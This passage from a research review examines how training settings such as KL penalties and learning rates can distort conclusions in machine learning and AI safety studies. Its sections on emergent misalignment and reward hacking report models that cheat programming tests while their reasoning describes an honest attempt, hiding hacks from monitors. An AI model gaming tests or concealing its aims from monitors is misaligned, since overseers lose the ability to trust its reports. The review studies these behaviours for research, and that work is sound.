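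After each run, a judge model scored answers to general questions, to see whether the misbehaviour had spread, and answers to new questions from the training subject. A good defence lowers the first score and leaves the second alone, because the narrow behaviour stands in for whatever a customer legitimately wants to teach the model. These are the percentages of answers judged misaligned but coherent:

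| Penalty λ | Medical: general questions | Medical: training subject | Legal: general questions | Legal: training subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

At λ = 0.3 and above, the penalty prevented emergent misalignment mainly because the model barely learned the bad legal advice and so had little to generalise from. If a study had reported only the results on the general questions, the penalty would have looked like a nearly perfect defence.

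At λ = 0.03, the KL penalty halves general misalignment in the medical runs, while the narrow behaviour looks unchanged. The narrow behaviour looks stable partly because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned and the penalty made answers more coherent. Among coherent answers only, narrow misalignment fell from about 76% to 66% and general misalignment from 22% to 11%, so general misalignment still fell much more proportionally. The contrast is stronger in the insecure code runs, where general misalignment fell from 4.01% to 0.54% and the narrow behaviour only from 51.60% to 50.23%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

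Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison, as a compromise. They then measured what it cost on harmless tasks:

| Task | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the usual symbols | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Algebra with + and × swapped | 0.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Reading questions in Faroese | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% |

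The penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped algebra and two harder versions of it. It did no harm in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, even though the model had scored zero before training. So the harm doesn't depend simply on how much a model has to learn. The penalty may do so much harm with swapped symbols because they contradict what the model already does with great confidence. In the reinforcement learning runs, stronger penalties reduced accuracy more, and at a coefficient of 1.0 accuracy ended at 61.3%, lower than before training.

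These drawbacks probably arise in part because the team measured KL divergence on the training examples, so the penalty discouraged the model from changing its output on the text it was supposed to learn. A penalty measured on unrelated prompts might stop misalignment from spreading with smaller drawbacks.

Another defence does better on the trade-off. It mixes in 5% of extra, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models give them a much lower probability than the original model does. In the medical runs, this left general misalignment at 1.48%, about the same as the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, but kept the narrow behaviour at 52.35%, compared with 35.77% under the penalty. Since the two defences allowed about the same amount of spread, learning less can't explain the advantage of the extra data. The protection from a KL penalty may be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study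 by Soligo and colleagues, in which misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty.

### Other settings that affect emergent misalignment

All the SFT runs by Kaczér and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, a LoRA rank of 32 and one epoch (about 340 steps). Their results don't show whether λ = 0.1 would still be enough for a customer who trained at a higher learning rate or for five epochs.

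A low LoRA rank does not by itself prevent emergent misalignment. Earlier studies that Kaczér and colleagues cite produced it in models as small as 500 million parameters, using rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. This does not show how much the rate of misalignment changes with rank.

According to one of the published peer reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of Betley's study, the training curve diverges at about 40 steps. An arm might therefore look safe only because it stopped before then or because a strong penalty had slowed it down. The same review notes that on a set of questions fixed in advance, misalignment was around 3% or less in every model except GPT-4o, a rate so low that almost any defence can appear to eliminate the problem.

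The choice of training data can affect misalignment more than many defences do. With identical settings, Kaczér and colleagues found general misalignment rates of 4.0% after training on insecure code and 25.3% after training on bad legal advice. In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the rates were 4.2% and 40.8%. Even secure code raised the smaller model's rate from 0.08% to 1.34%. The secure-code arm is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the insecure answers because it used the same training recipe. Against that baseline, the estimated effect falls from 3.9 percentage points to 2.7.

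### Reward hacking in open models

Emergent misalignment can also start from reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks in the company's own training environments later misbehaved in other settings. Outsiders couldn't check this because they lacked the models and training details. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

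The researchers trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on very hard programming problems whose tests could be cheated in three ways. For example, a model could end the program with a success code before the tests ran. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model was first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them.

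In the version with prompts, all four models learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tried (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). Misalignment was much less consistent, as was the penalty's effect on it. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misalignment rate of 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02. In a separate sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the highest rate was 8.6% without a penalty, and the same style of prompt gave 4.4% at β = 0.1.

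That second pair of figures comes from single runs, so it doesn't establish that a penalty halves misalignment. A lower β also made the models learn to hack faster, so a comparison at equal steps would have favoured the penalty. Golechha and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing most models just after hacking peaked, but they picked those checkpoints by hand, and two models can peak at different levels of hacking.

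Their own baseline has a mismatch. To find out how much misalignment came from hacking, they trained models on the same problems with the hacks disabled, but in the version with prompts they did this only at β = 0.02. A hacking model trained at β = 0 therefore differs from that baseline in both the hacks and the penalty. Some of its extra misalignment could come from the missing penalty, which would make the result partly a false alarm. The similar rates for the smaller Olmo model suggest that the error is small there, but it could matter for the larger model.

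The version with synthetic documents used β = 0 for every model, including the baselines. The larger Olmo model still became significantly more misaligned than its baseline, so hacking seems to cause some misalignment. The smaller model's misalignment reached 12.8% with one seed and 10.0% with another, but the evidence that hacking caused this is weaker because its baseline also drifted towards misalignment without any hacks. Most of the increase in both models came from one test of whether the model will frame a colleague.

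The penalty may also have hidden the effect of a proposed remedy. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable, in the hope that the behaviour won't spread to other situations. Golechha and colleagues tested this with the penalty at β = 0.02 and got less clear results than Anthropic had. They note that, based on later sweeps, they would expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty, which would have left more for the remedy to prevent.

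### Hacking without mentioning it

The penalty also had an unexpected effect. Models trained with it still hacked, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI changed only the penalty and found the same pattern in three seeds of the larger Olmo model. In a Qwen model of similar size, the reasoning was unfaithful in about 70% of cases without a penalty and in nearly all cases with one.

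The likely reason is that the hacks were simple enough to carry out without reasoning about them. The reward depended almost entirely on whether the tests passed, but the KL penalty also applied to the reasoning and pulled it towards what the original model would have written. When the team applied the penalty only to the program, about half of the unfaithful reasoning disappeared. Even a penalty that makes up only 2 to 3% of the total loss, as this one did, can change the reasoning a monitor sees.

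The KL penalty also complicates the results on misalignment. All three models learned to hack, but the two that reasoned openly about hacking had about three times the misalignment rate of the one that didn't. One of those two was trained without a KL penalty, and the other with a KL penalty plus a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning. A KL penalty therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, though it would have looked like a strong defence if the team had left out the model with the extra penalty.

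UK AISI suggests that a model which reasons openly about cheating absorbs the bad behaviour more deeply, while models with unfaithful reasoning merely memorise the hacks. A simpler possibility is that misalignment grows with KL distance, whatever the coefficient, since the models with unfaithful reasoning had moved much less from the original model on their reasoning text. Plotting misalignment against KL distance for all three kinds of run would help to decide between these explanations. Golechha and colleagues raise a third possibility in their original study, which is that misalignment is harder to detect in a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal its aims. If so, the measured rates are low partly because some misalignment went undetected.

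GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, while DAPO, the variant the team adapted, normally omits it. Two arms could therefore differ in whether they use a KL penalty just because each used its algorithm's defaults.

### Google's misapplied penalty

An unintended training difference can produce the same false reassurance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was on what the model wrote, not on KL distance, and the run was not part of any released model.

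Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, which on its own would look like a large gain in safety.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would fall only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect how the model wrote about its hacks, with little change in how many it admitted to.

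In a comparable run after Google fixed the mistake, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Suppose a team had used these two runs to test a new safety dataset, with the dataset only in the earlier run, and hadn't noticed that run's penalty. A monitor that read the reasoning would have shown a large improvement, and the team would have credited the dataset. They would have had to look for hacks in the solutions themselves to discover the error.

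## How often conclusions reverse when settings are varied or tuned

Google's team could tell that the misapplied penalty had distorted their results because they also had a comparable run without it, which most published findings lack. Individual cases show that a difference in settings can produce a false finding, but not how often. Some evidence on frequency comes from other parts of machine learning, where researchers have repeated published comparisons with varied or better-tuned settings, sometimes for enough claims to count how many conclusions reversed.

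### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Safety researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers years before they worked on chatbots. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on such altered images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and robust error is the rest. By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the basic method.

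TRADES, one of the best-known variants of adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that basic adversarial training did just as well if training stopped early. Its robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. TRADES also deteriorated with continued training and ended at 50.6%. Its developers had reported a version from before the decline, while the usual recipe for basic adversarial training had no early stop.

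Rice and colleagues wrote that early stopping could match the gains of "virtually all" recent methods. They also tried five general remedies for overfitting, in which a model fits its training data more closely but does worse on new data. Only one, adding a large set of extra images with machine-made labels, clearly improved results beyond early stopping alone. It lowered a smaller network's robust error from about 47% to 40.2%.

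*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, had three values. Three methods shared one combination of settings, and each of the other 18 had its own.

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the basic method's robust accuracy from 49.45% to 56.60%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed (85.87% and 86.07%), so a researcher who compared only that measure would have thought the two models equivalent.

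Pang and colleagues also ran both the basic method and TRADES at two values of weight decay. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks:

| | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads the basic method by 2.2 points when both use 0.0002 and by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. But its developers had used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for the basic method. Comparing the results at those mismatched values puts the basic method ahead by 1.3 points. The opposite mismatch would give TRADES a lead of 5.1 points.

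The retest that revealed the mismatch in stopping time also had a mismatch in weight decay, which probably made TRADES look slightly worse than it is. The remaining lead is small, and the table has no error bars. Pang and colleagues similarly warned that poor settings can also make a method that works look useless.

### Simulated robots

Reinforcement learning researchers found similar problems at about the same time, mostly on tasks in which a program learns to move a simulated body. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) varied settings that papers often left unexplained. They ran three published implementations of one algorithm, TRPO, on the HalfCheetah task, using networks of the same size. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

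They also found that matched settings could support opposite conclusions. With two layers of 64 units, a newer algorithm called PPO beat the lowest-scoring of those TRPO implementations by about 2,000 points. With layers of 400 and 300 units, PPO lost by about 1,000. Both algorithms had the same policy network each time. (There were only five runs per arm, and the second gap is about two standard errors.)

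Results can differ even when the settings are identical. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). They also compared four algorithms across tasks, and the ranking on HalfCheetah was the exact reverse of the ranking on the three other tasks.

Henderson and colleagues were measuring how large such effects can be, so their results don't give a rate of failed claims. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested a particular claim, that PPO outperforms TRPO because of a mechanism called clipping, which limits how far each update can change the program's behaviour. The standard PPO code also had nine extra features, such as rescaled rewards and a falling learning rate, which the TRPO baselines lacked.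 Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and extras:

| Task | PPO with extras | TRPO with extras | PPO without | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 1,030 | 674 | 586 |

The usual comparison, PPO with the extras against TRPO without them, gives PPO leads of 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the extras, PPO leads by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, and trails by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's advantage therefore came from features that could also have been added to TRPO.

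Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from unequal tuning. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of extras for TRPO but took PPO's from existing code.

Researchers found similar problems with other algorithms. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites work by Tucker and colleagues, who traced the gains from another proposed improvement to implementation details. To the experimenters' surprise, the paper's own 250,000 experiments showed that results also depend on the range of actions a program tries before it has learned anything.

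### Reinforcement learning on language models

Claims about reinforcement learning for language models are newer, and few have been carefully retested. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. One project, Logic-RL, compared three algorithms and found that PPO was clearly the best and GRPO the worst. Other projects got strong results from GRPO or modified versions of it. Because the projects used different models, data and settings, their conflicting results don't show which claim is wrong.

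A failure to learn can also be an artefact of settings. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that GRPO didn't improve a small web-browsing agent beyond its supervised starting point. As the title indicates, the failure depended on the learning rate. The study includes a positive control, a case where the same training pipeline should succeed, and attributes the failure to the task rather than a broken pipeline.

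*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), the best-controlled retest, supported the original belief that GRPO does better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, the model writes many answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to imitate them. Some researchers had attributed GRPO's advantage to the way it ignores problems that are too easy or too hard. If they were right, RFT should catch up when it trains only on the problems GRPO doesn't ignore.

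Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting puzzles and deliberately tuned the baseline, RFT, more than GRPO. Chaudhry ran RFT with nine combinations of learning rate and training length on each of three sets of prompts, or 27 runs in all, and ran GRPO with a single recipe from an earlier paper. Chaudhry committed to the main predictions and the criterion for success before training anything.

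GRPO still beat RFT on all three sets, by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 percentage points. A mismatch in tuning effort can't explain this, because it favoured RFT. Cut-off answers don't explain it either. GRPO's answers were more likely to hit the length limit and score zero, and GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong.

Selecting the useful problems didn't help RFT, contrary to Chaudhry's prediction. Collecting new answers for RFT in three rounds from the partly trained model closed about 30% of the largest gap.

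The experiment used one synthetic task and one model, with three seeds per arm. At least one RFT arm did best at the lowest learning rate searched, so an even lower rate might have worked better. But the tuned RFT models scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, compared with 67.3% before any training, so RFT would need more than a slight improvement to match GRPO.

### Model designs, optimizers and LoRA variants

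*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) used an automatic search to tune the LSTM, a long-established design, and two newer designs that their developers said predicted text better than the LSTM. After tuning, the LSTM beat both, reversing the two earlier conclusions.

Linguists sometimes train small language models to study which features of language a model can learn. In *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated three such studies while varying the hyperparameters within a practical range. Modest changes altered some conclusions about what the models could do, and could even reverse the ranking of models. They warn that earlier results may reflect how the models were optimized more than what each type of model tends to learn. A safety finding that one kind of model is more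 deceptive than another could be wrong for the same reason.

In optimizer research, careful tuning usually shrinks an advantage without reversing it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* retested ten rivals to AdamW with careful tuning and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast, although four had been advertised as twice as fast. The best of them was still about 1.3 times as fast on models with up to about half a billion parameters, but the rivals' speedups fell to 1.1 times at the largest model size. The paper attributes the larger claims to poorly tuned AdamW baselines. Many earlier papers had used settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

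Two careful retests can still disagree. In a separate benchmark, Semenov and colleagues ranked an optimizer called Mars ahead of Muon, while *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found the opposite. The latter paper attributes the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while the latter paper used batches of at least 400,000, apparently because each team chose a size that suited its hardware.

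Researchers have proposed many improvements to LoRA, some with very large reported gains. Lee and colleagues separately tuned plain LoRA and nine of these variants over learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude. On the smallest model, the best scores of all ten methods fell within 0.84 points of each other. They also tested four of the variants on larger models, where the gaps were at most 1.81 points at a LoRA rank of 128 and reached 2.15 points at a rank of 4.

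The results for one variant, PiSSA, show how a shared learning rate can produce almost any conclusion. PiSSA starts LoRA's small matrices from the strongest components of the original weights. These are mathematics scores for a model with a billion parameters, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate for both arms | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | +4.55 |
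| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | −4.30 |
| Each at its own best rate | 20.46% | 20.68% | +0.22 |

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reached a similar result, with its best variant scoring 75.59% on school mathematics and plain LoRA 75.51%. One exception is LoRA-One, which Lee and colleagues mention but didn't test. Its developers searched over learning rates and still found a gain of about 2%. Variants may also have benefits that these accuracy tests don't measure, such as less forgetting.

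### Rankings of training data

Many safety experiments compare datasets instead of methods, for example to find out which data weakens a model's refusals. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparisons between datasets depend on the learning rate. AI companies often choose data for a large model by training small models on several candidate datasets with identical settings. They then tune the large model's settings to the chosen dataset, so the dataset that did best in the small runs may be the wrong choice.

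In one example, a small model did better on a well-known web dataset than on a version with more of the repeated text removed. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order. Both learning rates were ordinary choices, and the result is an average over three seeds.

A simplified calculation explains how this can happen. After one training step at learning rate η, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

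Δᵢ = −aᵢη + bᵢη²

for dataset i. Here aᵢ measures how well the training gradient lines up with the gradient on the held-out text, and bᵢ depends on how the loss curves in that direction. At very low rates the first term dominates, so the dataset with the larger a looks better. If its b is larger too, the order flips at

η* = (aᵢ − aⱼ) / (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The smaller the difference between two datasets, the lower the learning rate at which their ranking can reverse, so small differences are the least trustworthy.

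Wang and colleagues then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the ranking with one from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. When the small models used the usual learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75 (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). At much lower rates, it was above 0.92. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75 means about 22% of the 253 pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.92 means about 12%. The difference in model size accounts for some of these errors, but it was the same at both learning rates.

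They recommend very low learning rates for small test runs. That makes sense for predicting which data will give the lowest loss, but it would be a bad way to measure how much training weakens a model's refusals, because a model that has barely changed will keep refusing whatever data it was trained on.

### The results together

Some of these studies stated a criterion for reversal. For those that didn't, the fourth column gives the comparison most relevant to the claim.

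| Re-evaluation | Claims tested | What varied | What counted as a reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Gains of recent adversarial training methods (no exact count) | When training stopped | The basic method does as well | "Virtually all" gains matched |
| Pang and colleagues | TRADES beats the basic method | Weight decay | The lead changes sides | 0 of 2 at equal settings, but yes when the settings are crossed |
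| Henderson and colleagues | Order of 4 algorithms on 4 tasks | The task | The order changes | Exact reverse on 1 task |
| Engstrom and colleagues | PPO beats TRPO on 3 tasks | Extra features in the code | The lead changes sides | 1 of 3 |
| Chaudhry | GRPO beats RFT on 3 prompt sets | Tuning of the baseline | The lead falls below twice the spread between seeds, or changes sides on harder problems | 0 of 3 |
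| *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* | 2 new designs beat the LSTM | Tuning of all arms | The LSTM wins | 2 of 2 |
| Ning and colleagues | Conclusions of 3 studies | Hyperparameters within a practical range | A conclusion or ranking changes | Some changed |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* | 4 optimizers are twice as fast as AdamW | Tuning of all arms | The speedup falls short of the claim | 4 of 4, with none above 1.4 times |
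| Lee and colleagues | 9 variants beat plain LoRA | Tuning of all arms | The lead shrinks to about 2 points or less | 9 of 9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Order of 253 pairs of datasets | Learning rate of the small models | The order differs from that of tuned larger models | Roughly 22% or more at usual rates, 12% or less at low ones |

### Why these figures don't give a general rate

Averaging the last column would be a mistake, because researchers rarely choose claims to retest at random. They tend to pick claims that are famous or look suspicious, or methods that failed when they tried to use them. Lee and colleagues list re-evaluations in at least ten other areas, from recommender systems to image generation. This shows that the problem is widespread, but we can't tell from a list of retests how many claims nobody retested.

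The effect of this selection can be large. Suppose a share p of all published claims would reverse, and researchers are k times as likely to retest a claim that would reverse as one that wouldn't. The share of retested claims that reverse is then

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose claims that would reverse are k times as likely to appear in published retests as claims that would hold. If 10% of all claims would reverse and k is 5, 36% of the retested claims will reverse. If half of the retested claims reverse, that would fit a true rate of 50% if k is 1, but only 17% if k is 5. Nobody has measured k. It is probably above 1, and a preference for publishing surprising results would raise it further.

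Wang and colleagues' figure is less prone to this problem because it covers every pair of datasets in the study, not just the doubtful ones. But the experimenters chose the 23 datasets, and some were close variants of each other, which makes changes in order more likely.

The reversal rate depends as much on how a reversal is defined as on which claims are chosen. TRPO overtakes PPO on one of three tasks, which gives a rate of 33%. If a lead must exceed the margin of error to count, PPO's lead disappears or reverses on two tasks, and the rate is 67%. PPO's lead shrinks by more than half on all three tasks, so counting that as a reversal gives 100%. Under the strictest definition, which requires the other method to come out ahead, the rate for the fastest optimizers would be zero, since they did beat AdamW.

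The claims within a study also aren't independent. Lee and colleagues compared all nine variants with the same plain LoRA, so most of the nine results can be explained by plain LoRA doing better with a suitable learning rate. Counting them as nine separate failures overstates the evidence. The same is true of the optimizers, which were all compared with the same AdamW baseline.

A retest can also be wrong. The comparison of early stopping with TRADES had mismatched weight decay, the comparison of PPO with TRPO had uneven tuning, and the two optimizer benchmarks contradict each other. A reversal in one of these studies means that the conclusion depends on the settings, not necessarily that the original was false.

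### The unknown rate in safety research

No study appears to have rerun the experiments from a representative sample of safety papers with varied or properly tuned settings and counted how many conclusions changed, so the reversal rate in safety research is unknown. Retests of particular safeguards, backdoors and training methods don't establish that rate, because researchers chose those targets for their prominence or because something looked wrong.

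Reversal rates from other fields may be too high or too low for AI safety research. A paper on a new optimizer or LoRA variant nearly always compares the researchers' own method with someone else's, which makes uneven tuning more likely. The same is true of papers that propose a safeguard. Papers that report a danger often compare a model before and after training, so there is no rival method to under-tune, but the choice of training recipe can still exaggerate the result.

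LoRA variants differ by a few points of accuracy, a gap that a small change in the learning rate can erase. Some safety effects are much larger. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened Llama-2's refusals at all eight settings in the original grid, so it would take a big change of settings to reverse that finding. But safety scores can vary a lot between seeds, which makes smaller effects less certain.

A reversal rate for durable safeguards would be hard to interpret without a stated limit on the attacker's effort, because the more attacks a retest includes, the more safeguards will fail.

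A first step that requires no training runs is to count how many papers could have the problem. Lee and colleagues did this for LoRA by checking 64 papers, 54 of them from major conferences and journals. In 46 of the 64, the results came from a fixed learning rate, and only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank. This kind of audit shows how many conclusions nobody has checked at other learning rates, but not how many are wrong, since a result at one learning rate may hold at all of them.

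Measuring the reversal rate itself would take a lot of compute. With a random sample of 30 claims, the margin of error could be as large as 18 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 10 would take nearly 100 claims. Testing each claim would mean training every arm at several learning rates, with several seeds. Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 training runs to answer one question about 23 datasets, with models of no more than a billion parameters.

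## How to detect a mismatch and what counts as a fair comparison

Checking a single finding takes far less work than measuring how often findings reverse across a whole field. Some checks need no training. The checks that take more work answer questions that the easier ones leave open, so it makes sense to start with the easiest and stop once the answer is clear.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to compare the arms' configuration files line by line. The files should list every value the training program used, including defaults, because arms can differ in a setting that nobody deliberately chose. It also helps to compare quantities that follow from the settings, such as the number of updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested replay, a safeguard that mixes 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each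 new task. Their plain and replay arms had the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. But the replay arms had more data, so they trained for 1,032 updates per task, compared with 936 for the plain arm.

Comparing files shows where the arms differ, but not how much each difference matters. It can't reveal a bug in the code, such as the wrong loss calculation in the RepNoise attack, or show how many trials went into choosing each value. It also won't catch a bad setting that all the arms share, like the 482-token limit in the study of misleading arguments.

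The next check is to rerun the baseline with the treatment's settings, which takes one run. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did this by putting the plain arm through the replay program. The safety examples took up space in the batches, but the loss ignored them. The models learned three tasks in turn (programming, German summaries and science questions), and these are the results at the end, averaged over three task orders:

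| Arm | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Plain, with replay's batches and updates | 71.2% | 4.9% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Replay, learning from safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay, imitating the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
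| Replay, both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The refusal rates are so high because the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Matching the batches and updates raised the attack success rate by at most 3.3 points, while learning from safe answers lowered it by 68.6 points on Mistral and 37.1 on Llama. The mismatch therefore can't explain replay's benefit, and it made replay look slightly less effective than it was.

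This check is incomplete because the treatment's settings may handicap the baseline, and it doesn't test the treatment at the baseline's settings.

Repeating each arm with several random seeds shows how large a gap chance could produce, but it can't detect a mismatch and can miss other sources of variation. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three seeds, the standard deviation of ASR was between 0.5 and 2.5 points. When they changed the task order, the plain Llama model's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, so varying only the seed would have made the result look far more certain than it was.

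A separate learning rate sweep for each arm shows whether the result depends on a rate that happened to favour one of them. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for part of its comparison. The paper proposes a safeguard, also called AsFT, for fine-tuning on data that may include harmful examples. Like SafeLoRA, the safeguard uses the direction given by the difference between a chat model and its unaligned predecessor. It penalises weight changes orthogonal to that direction. In the main comparison, every method used a learning rate of 0.00005. AsFT's average rate of harmful answers was 4.08%, compared with 6.76% for SafeLoRA, 14.80% for BEA and 16.16% for SafeInstr.

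Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate for AsFT, BEA and SafeInstr. BEA and SafeInstr worked well only in a narrow range, while AsFT worked in a wider one. The sweep is useful evidence, but it left out SafeLoRA, the closest competitor. SafeLoRA also has a threshold that determines which updates it adjusts. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised that threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 in a single test on Mistral, ASR fell from 77.5% to 50.4%. A lead of less than 3 points over SafeLoRA is therefore suspect until someone tunes both its learning rate and its threshold.

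The most informative check is a factorial design, which tests every combination of treatment and settings and can measure interactions between them. The number of combinations doubles with each additional two-valued setting, so a treatment and three settings need 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three seeds each.

The replay study has a factorial design, but it crosses two parts of the safeguard, learning from safe answers and imitating the original model. On Mistral, learning from safe answers lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 68.6 points on its own and by 39.6 points when the model also imitates the original. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 29.0 points. Substituting the matched plain arm changes the interaction only to 30.6 points.

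However, every run used a learning rate of 0.0002, the higher of the two rates at which Zhang and colleagues measured damage from fine-tuning. At the lower rate, 0.00002, the plain arm might lose far fewer refusals, so replay would have less loss to prevent. Running four more arms at that rate would show how much of replay's benefit remains.

### From suspicion to verdict

An invented example shows how to use the checks together. A paper reports that a safeguard lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 22% to 8%, based on one baseline model and one treated model. Its authors publish both models and the code. A reader suspects a mismatch because the baseline's settings come from an older paper.

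| Step | New training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the configuration files | 0 | The learning rate was 0.0002 for the baseline and 0.00005 for the treated model |
| Rerun the baseline at 0.00005 | 1 | Its ASR is 11%, so the gap is 3 points |
| Add two seeds per arm at 0.00005 | 4 | The averages stay at 11% and 8%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds |
| Sweep five learning rates in each arm | 7 | Both arms do best on the task at 0.0002, where ASR is 22% and 13% |
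| Add two seeds per arm at 0.0002 | 4 | The averages stay at 22% and 13% |

The sweep needs only seven new runs because three of the ten combinations already exist. The whole investigation takes 16.

The sweep shows that a developer who chose settings by task accuracy would use the high learning rate, where the gap is 9 points. With three seeds per arm, the standard error of a gap is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points, so the gap at the high rate is more than five standard errors. The 3-point gap at the low rate could well be chance, so someone who stopped after the second step might have concluded that the learning rate explains nearly everything.

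The claimed benefit shrinks from 14 points to 9 for a developer who tunes for the task, and it is small and uncertain for one who trains at the low rate. The last two steps also complete a factorial design with three seeds in each cell. The interaction is 6 points with a standard error of about 2.3, so the safeguard probably does help more at the high rate.

### Five standards of fairness

At the same low rate, the safeguard in this example gains 3 points. When each arm uses its own best rate for the task, it gains 9. Both comparisons are fair, but they answer different questions. There are at least five standards in use:

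| What the arms have in common | Question it answers |
|---|---|
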